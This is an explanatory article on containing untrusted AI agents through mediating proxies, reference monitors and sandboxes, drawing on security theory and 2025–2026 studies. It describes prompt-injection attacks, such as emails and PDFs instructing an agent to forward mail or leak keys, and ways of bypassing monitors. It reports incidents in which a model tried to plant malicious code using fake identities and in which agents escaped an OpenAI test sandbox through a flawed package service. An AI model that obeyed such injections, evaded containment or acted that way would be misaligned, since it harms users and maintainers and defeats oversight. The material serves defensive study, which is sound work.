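# The mediating proxy: containing capable but untrusted AI components

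## What the architecture is and why the model is treated as untrusted

A mediating proxy is ordinary, rule-following software that every action of an AI model must pass through before it takes effect. The model proposes an action, such as sending a message or opening a file, and the proxy allows or blocks it. Computer security has used this arrangement for decades. An operating system, for instance, checks each program's request for a file before granting it, because any program could be faulty or hostile. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies have begun to connect these models to mailboxes, bank accounts and computers.

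A person has an AI assistant that reads their email, looks up files on a shared drive and sends messages. They ask it to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. The language model inside the assistant can't fetch the emails or send the summary itself, because it only takes in and puts out text. Other software does both, and a proxy can sit in that software.

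### The agent loop

Engineers call such an assistant an agent, meaning a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that the model's output causes actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the loop step by step in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each tool and its arguments. The model then outputs either a plain-language reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the summary task, the first tool call might request a search of the mailbox for the project's name. The application parses the request, runs the search, appends the emails to the conversation and queries the model again. The next call might fetch a file that one of the emails mentions, and a later one might send the summary. The loop ends when the model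 produces a plain-language reply.

Costa and colleagues also define this mathematically. A model is a function from a conversation history and a list of tools to either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function from a datastore (here the mailbox and the drive) and some arguments to an altered datastore and a result. Only tools alter the datastore. In the simplest agent they define, the application makes every tool call that the model requests. A mediating proxy lets a call go ahead only if a policy, the set of rules that the proxy enforces, allows it.

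A real assistant can affect the outside world through more than its listed tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, noted that the reply itself can leak private data through the links and images it contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, defines the "action boundary" broadly, as every interface through which the agent reaches or affects a protected resource, including files, commands, the network and any stored state. A proxy that checks outgoing messages but not what the display window loads therefore mediates only some of the agent's effects.

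### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the conversation, usually to override the developer's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read while working, and never interacts with the assistant directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. An attacker can use it against the email assistant just by sending a message. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an order to forward the top item in the mailbox to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary, the application fetches the emails, and the order enters the conversation with them.

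A model may act on a line in a stranger's email because it can mistake that text for a message from its user. Each message in the conversation has a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give these roles different authority. But before every query the application joins all the messages into one string, where only tags mark the roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the way the model represents roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then ran it on text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output, the probe mostly identified it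 as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70 percent where it measured the most.

Developers can mark untrusted text more clearly with delimiters and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. How far they fall short depends partly on how many attempts an attacker makes. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, in coding environments, which show that attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Newer models may well do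 better, but an attacker can still make many attempts, for example by sending a hundred emails.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into one shared space of representations, with no enforced separation between them. A different architecture might escape this limit. *ASIDE* (2025) tries one that rotates the internal representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions. The resulting models score better at separating the two, even without dedicated safety training, but these scores don't guarantee separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists building a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart among the open research problems.

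### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have met this confusion before. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a half-written command, so a visitor who types SQL where the form expects a name can change the command. Parameterised queries solved this problem, which better recognition of malicious input had not. The programmer gives the database a query with a blank for the value, and the database fixes the query's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank, so the text can then only be a value, whatever it contains.

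The cure for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, as Narisetty and colleagues explain. A parser can't do this reliably with English, where "Forward this to Anna" may be an order in one email and a quotation in the next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the difficulty also lies in how the systems work, since a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a small unit of text).

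Even a clean separation of instructions from data would leave a problem, because people want agents to follow some of the instructions they come across. If the manager's email asks for the summary in a particular template, the assistant should use it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that learns to use software from its documentation, which is untrusted text full of instructions. The paper also notes that an attacker can do damage without any instruction, by planting a false value that ends up as an argument in a tool call. A wrong address in an email signature would be enough. So the placeholder in a prepared SQL query has no exact counterpart here, and Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation must come from outside the model.

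### The confused deputy, and a second reason for distrust

A hijacked assistant is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with the story of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

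The email assistant is in a similar position. It holds its owner's right to send mail, and it takes in text from anyone who has the owner's address. Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to give it capabilities, which are tokens that each designate a file and authorise writing to it, so that the user's authority and the compiler's own never mix. David C doubts that any such fix exists for a language model, describing it as "inherently confusable", and therefore advises using deterministic safeguards, meaning ones that contain no language model, to constrain what the system can do.

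A model may also choose a harmful action without being hijacked by an attacker. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. AISI ran the test with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. The attempt failed and, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, caused no harm that investigators could find. Asking such a model about its conduct beforehand gives little protection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replications, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

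A proxy can enforce its policy without identifying which reason applies. If the policy allows messages only to addresses in the owner's contacts, a request to write to any other address fails whether a planted email prompted it, the model misread the task, or the model was pursuing some aim of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* frames its requirements this way, and AISI (2026) similarly concluded from the July test that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

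The cause of the model's misbehavior still matters in some cases. A rule that blocks an action because untrusted text has entered the conversation doesn't help when the model goes wrong on trustworthy text alone. An attacker who plants an email may only want the model to send one forbidden message, while a capable model might look for flaws in the proxy itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore holds the proxy to the standard of an operating system's kernel, the core that must safely handle any request a hostile program can make.

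### What the attacker can do

A claim that a proxy is secure means little unless it states what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the threat model that has become standard in this literature. The attacker controls at least one source of content that the agent will read and knows the system's design, including the defence. The attacker can also keep revising the attack against that defence, which makes it an adaptive attack. The attacker has no access to the proxy or to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The threat model treats the developer's instructions and the user's own typing as trusted, and web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted. Someone attacking the email assistant may therefore have studied every rule in its policy and may send it any email, but cannot edit the policy.

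The defender needs to protect the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker may be able to observe some of the agent's actions from outside, since even a web search can be visible to whoever runs the website.

Trust in what the user types is the weakest of these assumptions. As Willison observed, people paste in text they have copied from elsewhere, and an attacker's words can then appear to be the user's own. The assumption about the weights is easier to give up. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's inherent behaviour, so it allows for a backdoor hidden in the weights. A guarantee that depends only on the proxy and its policy should hold even if there is one.

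### Measuring security and usefulness together

Much of the published evidence on these defences comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated accounts in which an agent does chores while attackers interfere. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four settings in *AgentDojo*: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; Slack; travel booking; and banking. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. The workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals account for 240 of these. The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, short deterministic programs inspect the accounts to check whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues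 avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. AgentDojo measures utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. Neither measure means much alone. A proxy that refused every action would reduce both to zero. An incompetent agent can also look secure, because in the original trials weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

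A low attack success rate also covers only the attacks that were tested. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve published defences that worked on or inside the model. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when researchers designed attacks against each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that proxies have yet to face a comparable independent test.

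### Four forms of proxy

Designers build mediating proxies in four main forms, and often combine them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network that a running program can reach. A tool gateway checks each tool call against a policy before running it. A dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model to plan, which never receives untrusted text, and another to read that text, which has no tools. Ordinary software connects the two. A labelling system tags each piece of data with its possible authors and permitted readers, and checks those tags before allowing an action. All four draw on an older idea from computer security, the reference monitor, which is a checking mechanism that runs on every request, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

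## The reference monitor: three requirements and what they can guarantee

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Until then the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, which does not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The email assistant would have its own row, and its cell in the mailbox column might contain "read"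 but not "delete".

Anderson required the checking mechanism to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without a complete analysis, nobody can know whether the mechanism works correctly in every case. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they too must resist tampering and be small enough to analyse.

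GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

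Anderson put little weight on such break-in tests as evidence of security. Testers who break in reveal a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. The panel was more hopeful about systems that do less, and thought existing computers could run a secure database as long as users could only submit queries, not write programs. An assistant with a handful of email functions is like a user of that database, while a coding agent that can run any command is closer to the users who worried the Air Force.

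### Four design principles

Narisetty and colleagues, along with other writers on agent security, also rely on the eight design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Four of them apply directly to a mediating proxy.

Complete mediation, Anderson's second requirement, means checking every access to every object. The checks must therefore also cover start-up, recovery and maintenance, and the system must reliably identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of reusing old approvals, because permissions change. If the owner removes someone from their contacts on Tuesday, the proxy shouldn't rely on an approval from Monday.

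Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires. An assistant that summarizes email doesn't need the power to delete it. Least privilege limits the damage when something else goes wrong and leaves fewer places to inspect afterwards.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to discover. If someone leaves a legitimate recipient off a list of permitted addresses, the assistant refuses to write to them and the owner soon complains. If the system instead used a list of forbidden addresses and someone left a dangerous one off, the message would go out and perhaps nobody would notice. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that applies the same principle when its checker crashes, blocking the agent's actions.

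Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Normal users don't make forbidden requests, so normal use doesn't expose a flaw that lets such requests through. Someone has to find the flaw by reading the code.

### The argument for a guarantee

These old ideas support a simple argument about language models:

1. Every effect of the model on the world passes through the proxy.
2. The proxy decides by a fixed function that no text can persuade.
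3. The policy refuses the harmful actions.

Therefore no output of the model, whatever the reason for it, can cause one of those actions.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state the core of this argument as a theorem. Their proxy, which they call a command gate, has a finite list of action types, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. The model proposes an action from the list. A checker that contains no language model then computes a function σ(action, parameters, context), which returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity and any labels on the data. If σ returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call. The theorem is that if σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, and every action goes through it, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action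 that is not on the list or that σ denies.

The proof is almost trivial because the conditions nearly contain the conclusion. The practical difficulty is making the conditions true. The theorem needs only the first two premises, so it would hold even for a policy that allowed everything. Any claim about preventing harm therefore depends on the third premise.

Bhattarai and Vu call their result "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". In their example, a PDF contains hidden text instructing the agent to email out a private key. The model may propose the email, but the gate blocks it because the key came from a confidential source. The model remains just as vulnerable to such instructions. The theorem also does not cover harm through permitted actions, such as a harmful email from a user who is allowed to send email.

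*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a similar theorem in more detail and checks its core with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The agent in the paper tests a client's website for security holes, so it has to be able to attack. A contract limits it to subdomains of example.com, two kinds of web request that only fetch information, and 10,000 requests in total. In the worked example, the monitor allows a request to a permitted page, which redirects the agent to a similar-looking address outside the client's domain. The monitor then refuses the request to that address. The theorem assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. But Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and can't check that a real installation sends every request through the monitor.

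### When an effect bypasses the proxy

Complete mediation is hard to achieve, partly because software offers many ways to do the same thing. A rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one. The proxy must also sit where it has access to the information the rule depends on. David and colleagues point out that a monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect where an encrypted web request is going, but not whether it fetches or submits information. To enforce the contract's limit on request types, the monitor has to act before the request is encrypted.

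Widely used software has failed to satisfy this premise. Many frameworks for building agents include an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of these frameworks. Five had a gate that acts before the action, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work. Another action from the same step could still take effect while the person was deciding, and a rejection then came too late. This happened 215 times in 1,200 runs with live models. The flaw did not appear on a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan fixed it by adding a gate outside the framework that holds every action until the decision arrives. This gate blocked all the measured violations, provided that every action went through it.

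*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that, by default, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit do not check whether a particular call is authorised and leave the developer to add that check.

This premise also assumes that the action the proxy approves is the one that takes place. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. The software between the model and the shell altered 12.0 percent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered the backslashes, the wrong action usually ran without any error message. These changes were accidental and mostly wasted users' time and money. But if such a change happens after the proxy's check, the computer runs a command that the proxy did not approve.

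### When text can influence the decision

A rule written in the model's prompt doesn't satisfy this premise, because the model decides whether to follow it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends it only for guiding the model. Moving the rule into separate software helps, but some rules depend on a question that ordinary software can't answer.

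*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. One caps how much the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Another forbids it to send anything after the user revokes its access. Software can check both by adding up amounts and remembering events. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information requires a fallible judge, such as a trained classifier. An attacker who controls the paragraph's wording may be able to change the judge's answer.

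*ActGov* (2026) is a borderline case. Its rules are fixed, and a language model never makes the final decision, but a model does supply some of the facts, such as whether an address in a tool call came from the user or from an untrusted email. If planted text misleads that model, a correct rule will produce the wrong decision. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoids one version of this problem by taking facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's own claim that the user has already confirmed a booking does not count as evidence.

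### When the policy permits the harm

A proxy can work perfectly and still allow a harmful action if its policy permits it. Yu and colleagues ran their gate on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated accounts described earlier. One rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or had paid before. Over 288 attacks, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, and the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of zero. But in eight of those runs, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permitted. The same rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

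Mistakes in writing the rules are also common. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written company policies into rules, then checked the results with ordinary software. The checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop. One company policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could start. A person would have understood that the policy was meant to allow those lookups, but a deterministic gate enforces the rule exactly as written.

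*ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Policies also grow quickly. In its experiments, *Tether* (2026) used a formally verified policy engine with a policy of 24 rules and many lists of exceptions.

### What a monitor can enforce even in principle

Even if every effect passes through the proxy and the proxy contains no mistakes, there are some policies it can't enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why this is true of any mechanism that watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has access to what the program has done so far, but not to what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

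Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that something never happens. Any run that breaks such a policy does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the policy. The monitor can stop the program just before that point. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and reading a file moves it from the first to the second. Sending is not permitted in the second state, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

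Policies of the form "this eventually happens" fall outside this class. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent asks to pay, the monitor can't tell whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever follows, the agent has broken the rule, but no one can detect the violation at any point because the confirmation could still come. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have complied.

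A monitor that can hold actions back does better, because it can keep the payment waiting until the agent also submits the confirmation, then release both. *Kairos* (2026) builds on this idea, which lets a monitor enforce more policies. Holding actions back only helps when they can wait, and the monitor must tell the agent if it later refuses one. Otherwise the agent will continue as though the payment had gone through.

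Adding a deadline means that a violation happens at a definite moment, but it doesn't make the requirement enforceable. Schneider notes that a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time, so even some safety properties are unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later built this limit into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

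Secrecy is harder for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its owner is free, but not let them learn why the owner is busy. Suppose there are two versions of the same week with the same free slots, but Tuesday morning is taken up by an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential job interview in the second. If the assistant offers Wednesday in the first version and Thursday in the second, its offers depend on the secret. A monitor that sees only one of these offers would find nothing wrong with it, because the slot is free.

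The policy here applies to pairs of runs. If two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must disclose the same thing in both. No single run can violate this policy, so a monitor that watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations. Pandey and colleagues also showed their test case to nine language models acting as judges. The models approved nearly every action when they saw the actions one by one, but objected when they saw the two runs side by side. Comparing runs isn't a complete solution, because language models vary their output at random, so a difference between two runs is only statistical evidence of a leak.

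The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule. A monitor could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons for the appointments. That would keep the reasons secret, but it would also block many legitimate attempts to schedule meetings. Systems that label data by origin make a similar tradeoff.

### Rules or a second model as judge

A second language model could check whether each proposed action looks safe. This is appealing because fixed rules cause so much trouble, and a model can interpret what a policy means and handle cases that nobody foresaw.

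The standard objection concerns error rates. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks is useless as a security boundary, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1 percent. Websites would be full of vulnerabilities if their protection against SQL injection failed that often. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who adapts to the detector should do better.

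Adding judges helps only up to a point. Any judge makes two kinds of mistake, missing attacks and blocking legitimate actions, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that the information available about an action determines the best possible trade-off between the two, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it.

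An injection can also hijack a model used as a judge, so AgentDojo scores its runs with ordinary programs. A rule that compares an address with a list gives the same answer however well the email is written. Such a rule is also faster. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that uses a model to check each consequential action, their simulations took 74 percent longer, while their own gate decided in microseconds.

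This is a strong case for using rules wherever someone can write the policy down precisely, as *From Alignment to Access Control* recommends. Judges can still be useful where no one can. For example, no fixed rule can recognise every paragraph that contains personal information, so the choice there is between a fallible check and none. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results from a language model that received structured facts and explicit guidance instead of raw code. Rules can also be too strict. In field tests of the method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, overly narrow policies made agents so much less useful that developers turned the protection off.

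*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 13 research papers on agent policies and found that seven enforce them with deterministic engines. Some commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do so too. But most policies that ordinary users write end up as plain-language requests that the model itself is supposed to follow.

Detectors and rules can also work together. Narisetty and colleagues accept that detectors have value as one layer of defence, since they reduce the number of incidents even though they can't put a limit on it. Schneider showed that ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so a detector that can only add refusals leaves the rules' guarantee intact, though it will also block some legitimate work. If the detector can overrule a refusal, the guarantee is lost, because an attacker only has to fool the detector.

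## Sandboxes: limiting what a running agent can reach

A coding agent can use a single tool call to run a program it has written, and that program can open files, start other programs and connect to the network without further calls. Developers therefore often run coding agents in a sandbox, which limits both the agent and everything it starts.

### Confinement and authorization

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered what can go wrong when people run someone else's program on their own data. Suppose a customer gives their income figures to a tax program. Authorization determines which files the program may open, and Lampson thought engineers already knew how to enforce such limits well enough. But the program needs the income figures to do its job, and once it has them it could send them to its author. The confinement problem is how to prevent this. A confined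 program can't transmit information to any program except the one that called it.

A confined program can still do its job badly. The tax program may calculate the wrong tax, and Lampson knew of no general technical solution to that, short of certifying the program. The customer at least has the wrong result as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. A modern sandbox has the same limit, because it restricts what an agent can touch but doesn't check whether a permitted act is wise. An agent with permission to edit a project's folder can still fill it with bad code.

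Data can escape from a program in more ways than one might expect. Lampson sorted them into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read, perhaps much later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, but which can also carry a message. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, because the program's owner gets a copy.
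- Covert channels, such as the load that the program puts on the computer, were never meant to carry information at all.

The simplest way to close all these channels is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, since a program needs the operating system even to read a file. He instead proposed transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it not to leak. He added masking, which requires a confined program to let its caller determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. A confined program must also keep no data between calls, because otherwise it could collect a customer's data and hand it over when its owner next ran it.

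### Four layers of isolation

Engineers usually build a sandbox from several layers. In the innermost layer, the operating system's kernel enforces limits on files and processes. To open a file or start another program, a program must send the kernel a request known as a system call. On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls a program can make, while AppArmor and Landlock can restrict which files it can open. The kernel can identify which process made each request, so it can apply the same limits to any script or program the agent launches. But the kernel contains millions of lines of code, and a flaw in a part the agent can reach may undo the limits. The whole kernel therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the limits to hold.

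A container goes further by giving a group of processes its own files, process list and network connection. A program inside normally cannot even refer to the rest of the machine. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, which lets them start quickly and use few resources but also means that a single kernel flaw can expose everything on the machine.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a separate kernel. An agent that takes control of this kernel still controls only the imitation. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the real hardware, and because it offers fewer operations than a kernel does, an attacker has fewer places to look for flaws. The hypervisor handles blocks of disk space and packets of network traffic, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a particular file or command. Some systems combine the two approaches. Kata Containers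 runs containers inside small virtual machines, and gVisor puts an additional kernel, running as an ordinary program, between a container and the real kernel.

None of this stops an agent with an open network connection from sending data anywhere. Developers therefore add a network proxy with a list of approved destinations and route all the sandbox's traffic through it. The proxy can read the address of each connection but usually not its encrypted contents. It also can't control what the approved servers do with the data they receive.

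### From stated rules to kernel checks

A user's rules tend to concern projects and tasks. For example, a programmer may want the agent to run the project's tests before every commit (a set of changes recorded in the project's history). But the kernel receives only requests to run a program or write to a file, and nothing in those requests identifies the tests. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the semantic gap.

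The study collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents. The files contained 1,361 policies, or statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Of these, only 17 percent were solely about the agent's reasoning or style, such as a request to explain its changes. Another 38 percent required checking the contents of files. A system could check 29 percent against a single event, such as one command, and the remaining 16 percent depended on the order of events or on where data had gone.

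Most of these policies also left out details that a machine would need. Of those that went beyond reasoning and style, only 26 percent named all the relevant commands and files. The rest relied on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, "Run the full test suite" means different commands in different projects, so no single kernel rule can cover them.

ActPlane uses the agent to fill in the missing details. The agent has already read the project, so it can translate the policy into a short rule in a special-purpose language. For a project written in the programming language Go, the rule on commits amounts to "stop any commit by this agent unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Go file." A compiler turns the rule into a table, and a checker inside the Linux kernel consults the table whenever a relevant event occurs. The checker records when the tests pass,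 but that result no longer counts once the agent changes a Go file. If the agent then tries to commit without running the tests again, the checker kills the process, and the agent receives an explanation of what to do first instead of the generic error an ordinary sandbox would return.

The rule still works if the agent puts the commit in a script and runs the script later. A proxy that checks only tool calls might allow the request to run that script. For operations that must never happen, such as deleting data, a rule can block the system call before it takes effect instead of killing the process afterwards.

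Zheng and colleagues let an untrusted agent write rules for itself, but they load the important rules before it starts. The agent can add restrictions later and can't remove or weaken the ones it inherited. An attacker who controls the agent could make the agent's own rules useless, but the inherited rules would still apply. Zheng and colleagues claim only that the agent's own rules help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

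### How well ActPlane worked

A model translated all 607 policies within ActPlane's scope into rules that compiled, at a cost of about three cents per policy. It is harder to tell whether the rules had the right effect. To test this, Zheng and colleagues prepared five sequences of actions for each of 38 policies, two that complied and three that violated the policy. One violation was direct, one went through a script, and one was hidden in a file that looked harmless.

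ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 percent of the 190 cases. The three alternatives scored between 45 and 49 percent: a language model that judged each tool call, simple pattern matching on tool calls, and a system that tracked data at the level of tools. Almost all their checks missed the violations hidden in files.

This score measures cooperation as well as enforcement, because a violation counted as resolved only if the agent then complied. When Zheng and colleagues removed the explanations but kept the same kernel checks, the score fell to 53.7 percent, even though ActPlane detected nearly as many violations as before. A hostile agent would ignore the explanations, so the detection rate matters more for security. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of violations, while the alternatives detected 34 to 40 percent. One round of rule corrections raised ActPlane's rate to 94.7 percent,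 although the corrections drew on the same cases that the rules had missed.

The errors came mainly from the translation. Overly narrow rules missed violations, and overly broad ones caused 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane wrongly interfered with a compliant agent. A rule that matches a command's name also doesn't cover other programs that do the same job, although the kernel can still check their file and network operations.

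A second experiment used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that involved an unsafe side effect, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. This time a model wrote the rules from the task description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside services that the kernel checks did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it. These conditions favoured ActPlane because the task description often mentioned the dangerous file or command, which it would not do if an attacker planted instructions in an email.

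The kernel checks add little overhead. With 32 rules active, they added 1.9 percent to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5 percent to a demanding software build. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 percent.

### When an approved destination can pass data on

Suppose a company runs an agent in a virtual machine and approves only one network destination, the company's mail server. The network proxy correctly refuses every other connection. The agent can still send the company's files to a stranger, because the mail server will deliver a message to any address.

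Email is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, but an email can hold whole documents, whereas he estimated that restricting the form of a bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. His transitivity rule would require the company to confine the mail server as well, for instance by having it deliver the agent's messages only within the company. His masking rule would require that the person who gave the agent its task determine what the agent could send and to whom. Enforcing such restrictions means checking recipients and contents, which takes a rule on tool calls rather than a list of destinations.

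The same problem arises with any approved server that stores data for others or makes connections of its own. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers found a flaw in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let an agent send data beyond its approved destinations.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

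In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI through a service they had permission to use. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work.

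OpenAI (2026) explained that the test environment had no direct internet access. Agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them connect to Artifactory, a third-party program that it hosted internally. Artifactory had its own internet connection, which it used to download packages from public sources, and it kept copies for the agents. It also had a previously unknown flaw, which the agents found and used to get out of the test environment.

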